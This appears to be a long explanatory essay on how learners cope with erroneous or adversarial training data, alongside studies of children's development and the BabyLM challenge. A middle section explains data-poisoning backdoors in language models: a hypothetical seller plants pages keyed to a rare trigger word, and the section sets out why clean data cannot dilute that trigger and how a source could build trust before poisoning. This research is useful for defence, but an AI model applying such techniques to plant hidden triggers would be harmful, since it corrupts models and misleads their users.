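This result matters for values because sources also differ on how to reply to an insult. If the finding carried over, the order of the data would influence which way of replying a model adopts, even if it had little effect on what the model can do. It may not carry over, because the team trained only on mathematics with short answers.

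The theory was good at predicting the direction of effects, such as separate stages favouring the style taught last, but bad at predicting their size. Its predictions of where an effect would change direction also failed. The condition about room for new knowledge fared worst. When the team restricted how much a model could change during fine-tuning, training on two skills together at first seemed to become harmful, as predicted. But when they gave the models being compared equal amounts of data, this reversal disappeared for one pair of skills and was too small to trust for the other. Short fine-tuning runs also do not settle what effect order has over trillions of tokens of pretraining, which other researchers have tested directly.

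To find out how often real data contradict themselves, the team examined about 42,500 repeated problems in one public collection of mathematics. In 161 cases, the two answers were the same number written differently. In about twenty times as many cases (3,153), they were different numbers, so at least one was probably wrong.

### Errors scattered at random

A learner can tolerate many errors in its training data if they are scattered. Suppose a program learns to read handwritten digits from labelled pictures, and someone replaces 60% of the labels with wrong digits chosen at random. Among the pictures of a 7, 40% still have the label "7" and each of the nine wrong digits gets under 7%, so the right label is still by far the most common.

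| Share of labels replaced | Correct label | Each wrong label, if errors are spread evenly | The wrong label, if all errors are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 4.4% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 6.7% | 60% |
| 89% | 11% | 9.9% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

With K possible labels and evenly spread errors, the correct label stays ahead as long as the share of wrong labels is below

(K − 1) / K

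which is 90% for ten digits. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that suitable neural networks can learn to classify as well as possible right up to this limit, given unlimited data. The limit is abrupt. At 89% the labels still point to the right answer, and at 90% they contain no information at all. If every error on a 7 turns it into a 1, the limit falls to 50%.

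Scattered errors do increase the amount of data a learner needs. To tell the correct label from any one wrong label with the same confidence, it needs roughly 500 times as many examples when 89% of labels are wrong as when 60% are, because the correct label's lead over each wrong one is so much smaller.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the two-label case through rankings. A learner tries out many possible rules and keeps the one that disagrees least with its data. If each label has the same chance of being flipped, then

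observed disagreement = flip rate + (1 − 2 × flip rate) × true error

With 20% of labels flipped at random, a rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. Both rules look much worse than they are, but the better one still disagrees with fewer labels. The same is true for any flip rate below 50%.

Real errors are seldom spread so evenly. The scanner that misread "modern" as "modem" would never have misread it as "banana". *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that wherever errors make a wrong label the most common one, no method that sees only the noisy labels can be relied on to find the right one, and more data of the same kind won't help. Where the right label is still the most common, ignoring the possibility of errors is close to the best strategy.

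Their example uses photographs that people had labelled carelessly. About 40% of the labels were wrong, but the team estimated that the label each picture was most likely to be given was wrong for at most 4% of the pictures. A simple classifier trained on these labels got 95.7% of test pictures right, using visual features that another model had learned without any labels. When Zhu and colleagues trained a large network from scratch on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the errors increased. Large networks can memorize individual mistakes, and the theorems about unlimited data do not rule this out.

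These results apply only partly to language models. For a classifier, only the top answer has to be right, but a language model's less likely answers matter too. If one page in fifty gave the square root of 4 as 3, a perfect predictor of those pages would give "3" a probability of 2%. A program that always picked the most likely token would never make the mistake, but one that drew tokens in proportion to their probabilities would make it about one time in fifty.

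### When someone chooses the errors

A person who wants to mislead a learner will choose the errors deliberately rather than scatter them at random. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s, often by looking at how to estimate an average. Suppose 100 people have an average height of 170 cm, and someone records one person's height as 17,000 cm. The average rises to 338 cm, while the median, the height of the person in the middle, hardly changes.

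Corrupted entries can shift the median too. If someone replaces a random 10% of the heights in a dataset with those of giants, the median rises by about 0.14 standard deviations, or about 1 cm if the standard deviation is 7 cm. Apart from chance variation, the rise is the same with a hundred entries or a hundred million, because the number of giants grows in proportion to the data.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why no cleverer method can remove this error entirely. A population averaging 170 cm with some false tall entries can produce exactly the same data as a population averaging 171 cm with some false short ones. Someone who sees only the data cannot tell which is true, even with unlimited data. For quantities that follow a bell curve, the best achievable error is, leaving out constant factors,

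error ≈ √(k / n) + ε

*Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) gives √(k/n) + ε as the established rate for the estimation error, measured in standard deviations. Here k is the number of quantities to estimate, n is the number of examples, and ε is the share of examples that an adversary controls. With one quantity and 5% corruption, going from 100 examples to a million shrinks the first term from 0.1 to 0.001, while the second stays at 0.05.

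This limit is harder to reach when estimating many quantities at once. Taking the median of each separately can give a total error that grows with the square root of their number, so the error with 10,000 quantities could be 100 times as large as with one. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that bad examples that each look ordinary can together shift the average a long way. Researchers have found practical algorithms that avoid this growth, but they assume that the good data follow a fairly regular pattern, and there is no guarantee that text from the web does.

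Classification has a similar limit. Suppose that one kind of picture makes up 1% of the honest examples, and an adversary spends all their effort on adding pictures of that kind with the wrong label. If the adversary supplies a share c of all the examples, the wrong labels match the right ones when

c = 0.01 × (1 − c), so c = 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99%

From then on, the learner can do no better than guess on those pictures. Kearns and Li proved that, in general, a learner that must keep its error below ε cannot tolerate an adversary who controls a share of ε / (1 + ε) or more of its examples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, calls random label errors relatively benign by comparison. A learner that must be right 99% of the time may be able to cope with random flips of nearly half its labels, but not with an adversary who controls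 1% of its examples.

### Why more clean data may not help

These limits assume that the adversary controls a fixed share of the data. But the vitamin seller from the earlier example has a fixed number of pages, so a developer might hope to dilute the pages' effect by adding honest text.

Enough clean data will outweigh planted pages on a common subject. Suppose one clean page in 100,000 explains that vitamins don't cure colds, and a vitamin seller plants 300 pages claiming that they do. In a collection of 10 million clean pages, the seller's 300 pages outnumber the 100 accurate ones. In a collection of a billion, there are 10,000 accurate pages against the same 300. But if the seller's pages recommend the vitamins only after the trigger word "velmorin", which appears in no clean page, all the evidence about what follows that word comes from the seller in both collections.

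In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the best learner needs n clean examples to get a particular answer right, then a training set of N examples can tolerate tampering with at most about N / n of them. They prove this for several simple kinds of task.

One of these tasks resembles learning a telephone directory, where knowing one person's number doesn't help you learn another's. With a million people and 100 million entries, each person has about 100 entries, so roughly 100 false ones are enough to corrupt any one number. Doubling the honest entries doubles the number of false ones needed. At the other extreme, suppose that the 100 million examples fall into ten obvious groups, each with a single answer. About ten examples are enough to learn an answer, and the adversary would have to tamper with about ten million to corrupt it. Dilution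 therefore protects a pattern shared by many examples much better than an isolated fact, and it doesn't protect a name that appears in no honest entry.

A prompt containing "velmorin" also contains ordinary words that the clean data cover well, so a learner that ignored unfamiliar words would answer as usual. A linear learner need not, as the geometry of the two textbooks shows. Clean examples change the model only along directions in which they themselves vary. If none of them contains the trigger, the trigger lies at right angles to all those directions, so training on them leaves the planted response in place, whether that training comes before or after the corrupted examples. In a real network the directions may overlap a little, and clean training might then weaken the planted response.

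Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single planted example can be enough to create a backdoor in linear models and in a simple type of neural network. The attacker does not need to see the other training examples. If the clean data do not vary in the direction of the planted example, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same answers on ordinary inputs as one trained only on clean data.

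The theorem allows the planted example to have extreme numerical values, which a sentence on a web page cannot have in the same way. Peinemann and colleagues also did not examine whether a filter would notice the example. In the models studied in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), making a trigger more conspicuous increases its effect only up to a point, after which the effect declines. A single web page may therefore do nothing to a large language model. The prediction that the amount of clean data matters little has some practical support. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a small language model in which the number of poisoned examples mattered but their share of the data did not.

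A developer could weaken the seller's backdoor by adding honest pages that use the word "velmorin", but would have to know the word first.

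## What studies of children show

The case for giving AI a human-like upbringing depends partly on what such an upbringing does for children. Psychologists can't withhold a normal upbringing to find out, but they can study children who grew up without one part of it and children who learned a language from parents who regularly made mistakes in it. Laboratory experiments add some better-controlled comparisons.

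### Children without families

In most studies of orphanages, the children who stay behind may have been worse off all along, because families may adopt the healthiest first. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by drawing numbers from a hat to assign 68 of 136 abandoned infants and toddlers to foster care and the other 68 to stay in the city's institutions (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007, *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*). Such institutions tend to have few caregivers, who often don't respond to a child, and the children all eat, sleep and use the toilet on the same schedule.

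Bucharest had almost no foster care when a Romanian minister invited the study, so the researchers recruited 56 foster families themselves. The authorities could still move the other children into families too. Psychologists tested the children at 42 months with a scale of infant development and at 54 months with an IQ test.

| Group | Score at 42 months | Score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in an institution | 77.1 | 73.3 |
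| Assigned to foster care (all) | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| – placed before 18 months | 94.4 | 84.8 |
| – placed at 18 to 24 months | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| – placed at 24 to 30 months | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| – placed after 30 months | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Raised by their own families | 103.4 | 109.3 |

Foster care raised scores by 8.6 points at the first test and 7.7 at the second. The true benefit is probably larger, because only 20 of the 68 children assigned to institutions still lived in one by 54 months, and the analysis counted every child in their originally assigned group. The foster children still scored 28 points lower than children who had grown up with their own families. Some of that gap may have begun before birth, since the abandoned children weighed about 570 grams less at birth.

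Children who moved earlier generally did better, which raises the question of whether there is an age after which moving is too late. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* distinguishes a sensitive period, when experience has unusually strong effects, from a critical period, when missing input means the permanent loss of an ability. The Bucharest scores support a sensitive period at most. The draw from the hat determined which children got a family but not their age at placement. By the last test, a child placed at 12 months had spent 42 months with the family, compared with 24 months for a child placed at 30 months, so the effect of moving earlier is hard to separate from the effect of spending longer in a family. The advantage of early placement on the IQ test was also uncertain. It was on the edge of statistical significance when the team divided the children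 at 24 or 26 months, and well short of it at 20, 22 or 28.

Brain recordings at age eight add some support for the deadline. *Timing of Intervention* (Vanderwert, Marshall and colleagues, 2010) found that foster care had increased one kind of electrical activity, most in children placed before 24 months. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) pooled nearly 20 years of assessments, and Somers, writing for Vanderbilt University, reports that gains in cognition, physical growth and mental health lasted into late adolescence.

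British families adopted another group of Romanian children after the country's regime fell in 1989. Hardly any child had left the institutions before then, which reduces the risk that the healthiest had already gone. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that children who had spent more than six months in an institution still had problems as adults. These included symptoms resembling autism and ADHD, emotional difficulties and a lack of normal reserve with strangers, but not cognitive impairment. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who had spent less than six months there were largely unaffected.

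In these adoptees, ability recovered further than social behaviour did, which fits the idea that the two have different requirements. This is weaker evidence about values, because a person can be anxious, inattentive or too friendly with strangers and still be kind and honest. The Bucharest result closest to values concerns temper. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* compared the two groups again at 16.

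The Romanian studies show that a learner with good innate equipment (Yudkowsky's "machinery") can still do badly without the right input (his "lever"). They don't show which input the children needed, because a foster home supplied conversation, attention and affection all at once. The need probably comes from biology. Nelson and colleagues start from the view that mammalian brains need an "expectable" environment to develop normally, with patterned light, language and responsive caregivers. Nobody has built such a need into a language model.

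### A first language learned late

Deafness can separate language from the rest of childhood, because a deaf child may have a loving family and still receive very little language. About 90% to 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, according to *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language*, and most of those children aren't exposed to a sign language in early childhood. Lip-reading gives them only part of what people say, because many of the movements that produce speech aren't visible.

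*American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* summarizes a study of 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language (ASL) every day for at least 30 years. All of them understood its basic word order almost perfectly. Those who had first met ASL after the age of 12 had trouble with morphology, the meaningful parts that signers combine within a sign, much as English speakers add "-ed" to a verb. They left out required parts and used others inconsistently. Even people who had started between the ages of four and six scored lower than those who had signed from birth.

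Thirty years of practice is about six times what a five-year-old has had, so too little practice can't easily explain this, though poor-quality practice might. Children of deaf parents may see fluent signing at home, while others often learn at school from people who are not native signers. *On the Reliability of the Notion of Native Signer and Its Risks* accepts that this difference contributes but doubts that it is the full explanation, because many deaf parents learned to sign late themselves.

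The deadline also seems to apply more to learning any first language than to learning a particular one. In *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, Cormier and colleagues (2012) asked deaf users of British Sign Language to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The later people had started learning it, the less accurate they were, up to a starting age of about eight, after which starting age made no difference. Cormier and colleagues suggest that the later starters already had English as a first language and built on it. People without an earlier language may have trouble with more than morphology. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* found effects on the order of subject and object in simple sentences, which the 30 adults in the older study had mastered.

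Enough rereading removed the effect of order for the linear learner with two textbooks, but thirty years of practice didn't remove it for late signers. The most likely reason is that the human brain becomes less changeable with age, on a schedule that nobody can reset. Engineers do something similar when they lower a model's learning rate towards the end of training, but they choose when to lower it and can raise it again.

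### How much help children get

Adults in many cultures talk to small children in simplified, repetitive sentences, known as child-directed speech, which is the nearest thing to a natural curriculum. *The Emergence of Modern Languages* reviews evidence that this speech helps children learn sounds, find the boundaries between words and, above all, build a vocabulary. Talkative parents may also pass on genes for verbal ability, but the review concludes that the speech itself causes some of the benefit.

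Many children hear very little speech addressed to them. *Child-caregiver interaction in two remote Indigenous Australian communities* cites researchers who found that adults in Kenya, Samoa, Guatemala, Java, Papua New Guinea and elsewhere did not treat infants as partners in conversation. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that, in recordings, Shipibo-Konibo children in the Peruvian Amazon heard 3.9 minutes an hour of speech addressed to them and 16.3 minutes of other people's talk. Earlier studies had found 3.6 and 21.1 minutes among the Tseltal Maya of Mexico, and 3.1 and 35.9 among speakers of Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. The studies used somewhat different methods, so small differences between these figures mean little.

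Tseltal mothers carry their babies on their backs for most of the day and rarely speak to them, but the children still learn to talk. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* tested 21 of these babies, aged 5 to 15 months and not yet walking, by measuring where they looked when they heard common nouns. The babies understood many words.

Speaking little to infants may have drawbacks. Some of the researchers who described communities where this is common thought that children there might start talking relatively late. The Tsimane', farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon, also speak little to infants. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* found that Tsimane' children and adults did worse at repeating made-up words than people in earlier studies elsewhere, but the comparison is loose because the word lists and much else differed.

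Child-directed speech also varies between communities. *Vowel acoustics of Nungon child-directed speech, adult dyadic conversation, and foreigner-directed monologues* reports that adults in one village where people speak Nungon, another language of Papua New Guinea, raised their pitch for two- and three-year-olds. They exaggerated their vowels for a foreigner but not for the children, although adults are commonly thought to pronounce vowels especially clearly for children.

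A simplified curriculum is therefore common and useful, but children can learn a language without much of one. This fits Lancy's finding that adults in most cultures seldom teach on purpose, and Frank's view that parents don't typically tune their speech to a child's level. However, easy language may come from other children, who supplied 1.8 of the 3.9 minutes among the Shipibo-Konibo.

Children learn language without lessons, but they can also see what people are talking about, so a machine might not be able to learn it from just a transcript of the sentences they hear.

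### Learning from parents who make mistakes

A deaf boy whom researchers call Simon learned ASL entirely from his parents, who were also deaf but had not learned it until after the age of 15. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, tested him at seven and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers. On the parts of verbs that describe motion, his parents were right about 70–75% of the time and Simon almost 90%, as Newport (2016), in *Statistical language learning*, recounts. On most of these forms he did as well as the children of native signers. (He lagged on one especially complicated set.)

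Simon was one child, so the next step was an experiment. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught adults and children a made-up language in which a meaningless word, used roughly as English uses "the", followed some nouns but not others, with no rule governing when. Most adults reproduced this inconsistency. Of seven children who heard the word after 60% of nouns, five followed a rule of their own, but only one of them used the word every time, while the other four never used it.

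This looks less like repair than Simon's case does, but the way the children were taught may explain it. The experimenter had first taught the nouns on their own, and counting those lessons, only 35% of nouns came with the little word. The children who dropped it may therefore have picked the more common pattern. The experiment was also tiny, with only four adults hearing the same inconsistent version. Two of them dropped the word too, and the difference between age groups was clear only when the researchers included adults from an earlier experiment.

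In *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) used a better design. A short word followed every noun, but the choice of word varied at random. They counted how often learners used the most common of these words.

| Share in the language | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (one alternative) | 86% | not tested | 67% |
| 60% (one alternative) | 73% | 60% | 63% |
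| 40% (eleven alternatives) | 81% | 49% | 45% |

The groups had only 8 to 16 people each, but throughout, adults matched what they heard and young children exaggerated it. By seven or eight, children resembled adults. The younger ones weren't simply ignoring rare words. In another version, a third of the nouns always took the rarer word, and five- and six-year-olds learned which ones. They had also noticed the rarer word in the 60% version, since they rated sentences containing it almost as highly as the others.

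The adults behaved like a program that samples a language model's tokens in proportion to their probabilities, while the young children were closer to a program that always picks the most likely one. Two learners may know much the same about their input and still differ in how many of its errors they repeat.

A simple mechanism can produce the children's pattern without any innate knowledge of grammar. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in a mathematical paper also called *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, treat a habit as something like a slider. Give it notches from 0 to 10, and let notch 7 mean that the child uses the right form 70% of the time. Each right form from a parent moves the slider up a notch, and each wrong one moves it down, unless it is already at the end. If the parents are right 70% of the time, each notch becomes 70/30, or 2.33, times as likely as the one below it, so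 the slider spends most of its time near the top:

parents right 70% of the time → child right about 93% of the time

With only five steps from bottom to top the child reaches 86%, and with a hundred 99%, so smaller learning steps make for more regular speech. Mandelshtam and Komarova proved that, for two competing forms, such a learner always uses the majority form more often than its source does, and they could account for several features of Simon's signing. But the slider has no idea which form is right. Suppose the parents use the right form 40% of the time and make the same mistake the other 60%:

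parents right 40% of the time → child right about 19% of the time

Simon's parents made scattered errors rather than lopsided ones, so the right form usually remained the most common. Austin and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a girl named Sarah, whose hearing mother produced the required forms only about 15% of the time. Her mother's other attempts varied so much that no single mistake dominated, and at ten Sarah used consistent forms 76% of the time. If her mother had always made the same mistake, Sarah would probably have learned it.

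Children also change things that aren't errors. *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development* describes an experiment with a perfectly consistent language in which adjectives went on one side of the noun and numbers on the other. Adults reproduced it exactly. The children typically moved both to the same side, as Newport says almost 80% of surveyed languages do. A tendency to regularize helps when the true pattern is regular but introduces errors when it isn't.

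One theory says how much irregularity a rule can bear. According to the Tolerance Principle, as *The threshold of rule productivity in infants* explains it, a child adopts a rule covering N words, exceptions included, only if the number of exceptions is no more than

N / ln N

The formula allows 4 exceptions to a rule that covers 10 words and 144 to a rule that covers 1,000, so the tolerable share falls from 40% to about 14%. It counts different words, so hearing "went" a thousand times adds only one exception to the rule that the past tense ends in "-ed". A language model, however, trains on every repetition unless its developers remove duplicates first.

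Nobody is sure why young children regularize more than adults. Hudson Kam and Newport suspected that children can't keep track of complicated variation, but *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* points out that limited memory doesn't reliably have this effect in other experiments. Children probably regularize outside language too. When adults guess which of two lights will flash next, they usually pick a light that flashes 70% of the time on about 70% of their guesses. Children more often stick with one light or invent a pattern. If the cause is general, an engineer could imitate it in a machine without copying anything specific to the human ability to learn grammar.

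### Whom preschoolers believe

Simon's parents weren't trying to mislead him, but children also meet people who are unreliable or dishonest, and they don't believe everyone equally. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment, in which two people name objects the child already knows, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. When both then offer names for an unfamiliar object, preschoolers tend to accept the name from the person who was right before. Children do this fairly reliably from about age four.

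Preschoolers have a modest preference for confident speakers. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, children who knew nothing else about two speakers sided with the more confident one in 59% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. If they had first heard the confident speaker give wrong information about familiar animals, they sided with that speaker in only about 40% of trials, so past errors counted for more than confidence.

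Children also use cues unrelated to knowledge. When two people seem equally reliable, young children prefer the one who has a native accent or shares their gender, according to *Development of strategic social information seeking*. These shortcuts may work in a village where familiar people usually mean well, but a stranger can exploit them by imitating the local accent.

A learner can distrust a source because of its record only if it knows who said what and has caught that source in a mistake. A standard training step doesn't keep track of who said what or check for mistakes. A model may learn to expect falsehoods on certain kinds of page, but training doesn't change its parameters any less when the same author has been wrong before. Developers could score sources and give bad ones less weight. The vitamin seller could get around this as a swindler could with a four-year-old, by first building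 a record of accuracy, in this case publishing accurate pages for years before the first one that mentions "velmorin".

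## Models trained on what children see and hear

A researcher with a recording of a baby's first year can shuffle it, reverse it or replace it with an encyclopedia, and train a model on each version. Most such experiments test the content or order of a child's input, though in a few, one model takes the role of parent to another. The earliest experiments tested order.

### Starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from a simplified, made-up version of English. Some sentences had a clause nested inside them, as in "boys who chase the dog see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network had to retain the plural subject "boys" while processing "the dog".

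The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and raised the share of sentences with nested clauses in steps. It also succeeded on the full language when he limited its memory at first, by wiping its record of earlier words every few words, and extended the memory as training went on. Elman suggested that children might learn language well partly because they can't take in much of it at once.

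Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result. Their networks learned the full language without any special preparation, and holding back the complex sentences often made them worse. The case for starting small weakened further when they made the language more realistic by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's network had failed because its connections started too close to zero. If so, his result reflected a poorly chosen setting rather than a general rule of development, and the same could be true of any later experiment in which one training order beats another.

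### Through a baby's eyes

The best evidence for training models on data in the order a child experiences it comes from vision. *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, 2023) used video from head cameras that 29 babies wore at home. The youngest, at two to four months, could hardly control their posture. The middle group, at six to eight months, were learning to sit and crawl, and the oldest, at ten to twelve months, were starting to walk. Each group supplied about 40 hours of video.

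The models learned from short video clips by filling in the 90% of the picture that was hidden, so nobody had to label the clips. Training had three stages of equal length. Some models trained on the age groups from youngest to oldest, and others in reverse. A third set trained on a random mixture of ages throughout, and a fourth started with video from adults' head cameras before moving on to the two older groups of babies.

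The team then tested whether what the models had learned was useful for new videos. In one test, a model scored a point if the clip it treated as most similar to a new one showed the same kind of action. The clips came from two collections, one of people handling everyday objects and one of YouTube clips of activities such as cycling and playing the flute.

| Order of training | Everyday objects, after stage 1 | Everyday objects, at the end | YouTube, after stage 1 | YouTube, at the end |
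|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest babies first | 14.9% | 21.8% | 19.3% | 24.2% |
| Oldest babies first | 10.1% | 17.7% | 10.7% | 20.8% |
| Random mixture of ages | 11.7% | 20.7% | 12.5% | 22.8% |
| Adults first | 10.5% | 19.1% | 12.3% | 21.7% |

An untrained model scored 10.1% and 10.7%, so this test detected no learning from the first stage in the models that began with data from the oldest babies.

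The natural order scored highest on both tests, but its lead over the random mixture shrank from 3.2 points to 1.1 on one and from 6.8 to 1.4 on the other. With only three runs for each order, a lead of about one point is weak evidence. The lead over the reversed order held up better, at 4.1 and 3.4 points. However, the reversed models were no better than untrained ones until the last stage, when they trained on the youngest babies' video. They finished slightly above where the youngest-first models had been after one stage. Much of the reversed order's disadvantage therefore seems to come from wasting the first two stages.

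Sheybani and colleagues think the youngest babies' video is so useful because it is slow and simple. A baby who can't sit up sees much the same view for a long time, and that view tends to contain few edges. They repeated the experiment with single frames, which removed the difference in speed, and with images from each age group chosen so that about 6% of the pixels lay on an edge. Both changes greatly reduced the gap between the natural and reversed orders.

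The effect was also smaller with two other learning methods. With AdamW, an elaborate form of gradient descent common in language-model training, the two orders ended up about level on the team's object-recognition test. Longer training also let the reversed order nearly catch up, much as repeated passes removed the effect of order for the linear learner with two textbooks. Sheybani and colleagues suggest that early experience may limit later learning even if the brain doesn't change with age, but these results fit a head start better than a permanent limit.

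A child's view may help a model learn, whatever order the pictures come in. In an earlier experiment, a network learned to recognize objects better from toddlers' head-camera pictures than from pictures taken by head cameras on adults in the same room. Toddlers bring toys close to their faces, so the toys fill more of the picture.

### Learning words from one child

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues at New York University trained a model on words as well as pictures. They used 61 hours of recordings from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the time the child was awake. For each utterance, such as "do you want the ball?", the model received a transcript and video frames from the same moment. Training made the model's internal representations of the transcript and the frames more similar,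 and made its representations of words and frames that had not occurred together less similar.

In the test, the model had to match a word to one of four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the team shuffled the recordings so that words no longer matched their pictures, the score fell almost to chance. On photographs of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, the model scored only about 35%.

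The experiment shows that a model can learn some word meanings from one child's experience without any built-in rule about how words work. But most of those words named things visible on camera, and the transcripts had already divided the speech into words, which a baby has to do without help.

Because one child might have been unusual, Vong and Brenden Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, used automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours of recordings from three children. Models learned to match words to objects from each child's data, although what they learned varied from child to child. Another 2025 study, *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language models*, found that children relatively rarely hear a word while looking at the thing it names. This makes a child's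 recordings harder to learn from than the captioned pictures engineers usually use.

Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, shows what can go missing when there are no pictures at all. Suppose a toddler sees a dog and an unfamiliar gadget and hears "look at the dax". The toddler tends to assume that "dax" means the gadget, because the dog already has a name. Cacioli trained 45 small language models on about four million words of American parents' speech and looked for a similar habit. The prompts were of this kind:

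"there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a …"

After "that is a ball", a learner that expects each thing to have its own name should favour "cup". Instead, the sentence made the models more likely to produce "ball" in 85% to 100% of tests, depending on the model's size and training. The effect weakened as the models got better at predicting speech, but it never reversed.

The models had correctly learned the patterns in their data. When parents say one of the nouns in the test, they repeat it within the next three sentences about 36% of the time, and they hardly ever contrast two of these nouns in one sentence. Cacioli notes that all the earlier models with the child's habit had pictures or some other stand-in for objects, and argues that a learner may need these to develop the habit. Pictures may not be enough, since even advanced models that handle both pictures and text have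 shown the habit only weakly.

### A competition with a word limit

The largest body of evidence about language comes from the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The larger limit is the usual estimate of how many words a child encounters by early adolescence, and the smaller one covers the first two to five years.

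One of the main tests gives a model pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" and checks which one it assigns a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. In the first round, in 2023, the winning entry scored 85% after training on 100 million words, about three points below people. Llama 2, a large model from Meta, scored 84% after training on two trillion tokens, roughly 15,000 times as much text. The comparison covers only grammar, and Llama 2 was far ahead in knowledge of the world.

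| Round | Winner, 100 million words | Winner, 10 million words | How curricula did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | ELC-BERT | 13 of 31 teams tried one, mostly without consistent gains |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | GPT-BERT | Most popular approach, but not high-scoring on average |
| 2025 | Simple Diffusion | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Most popular approach again, but not the most effective |

For 2025, the table lists the winners on language tasks. Other entries won a separate prize for resembling people, for instance by having more difficulty with words that people find hard to read.

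None of these winners learned much like a child. ELC-BERT read its 100 million words more than 450 times. It also learned by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides, whereas a listener has only the words already spoken. Bazin and colleagues find that models that use both sides do better on grammar than those that only predict the next word. GPT-BERT, the winner in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), combined both methods.

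From 2025 the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge allowed no more than ten passes through the text, partly because repeating it hundreds of times was so unlike childhood. They retrained GPT-BERT under the new rule as a baseline, and it beat every entry in the 100-million-word category on the language tasks. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best version averaged 63.0, against 58.4 for the winning entry.

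Many kinds of curriculum failed. Warstadt and colleagues list teams that sorted sentences by length, word rarity or grammatical complexity, and others that expanded the vocabulary during training. One team tested a range of these schemes with careful controls and won a prize for its negative result. AMLM-Hard-Decay did adapt its training as the model learned, by hiding words the model had trouble predicting, but that order depends on the model's mistakes and not on a child's age.

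Adding pictures or teachers has not helped much either. No entry with pictures beat the organizers' own models in 2024, and neither did the only such entry in 2025. The rules may be partly to blame, because teams had to use ready-made descriptions of the images and could not train the visual part themselves.

In the best teacher-based entry of 2025, a small model completed stories and a larger one scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The entry averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, barely above the organizers' own teacher-based model at 54.1. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry with a teacher outperformed those trained only on text. The organizers closed the separate categories for pictures and teachers in the 2026 round, though teams could still use both.

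That round added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. As of 6 May 2026, the best grammar scores on the leaderboard were 80.75% in English, 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). GPT-BERT reached 86% in English in 2024, before the limit on passes took effect.

### Does it help to read what parents say?

The BabyLM collections are only partly child-directed speech. In 2023, such speech made up about 5% of the words, and film subtitles made up 31%. A better way to test the effect of child-directed speech is to train similar models on equal amounts of it and of something else, usually Wikipedia.

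The first results looked promising. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) describe a 2021 model trained on 5 million words of speech to children. On a grammar test that used only words children know, it matched a much larger model trained on 30 billion words. Another team found that training on speech to children, ordered by the children's age, beat training on Wikipedia by over 10% in five languages.

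Later work was less encouraging. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of child-appropriate text in 45 languages, cites a study in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve models' grammar in English, French or German. It also describes a German experiment in which complex sentences helped models learn syntax, while the fragments and questions common in talk with children ("all gone", "where's the kitty?") helped them learn words.

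In September 2026 Bazin and colleagues compared the best-known models of this kind and found no consistent pattern. A model trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same grammar score as an otherwise similar model trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another study, a model trained on a child-like mixture did better than one trained on Wikipedia. Only about 10% of the training data for the GPT-BERT model that won in 2024 was child-directed speech, and the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word category used none.

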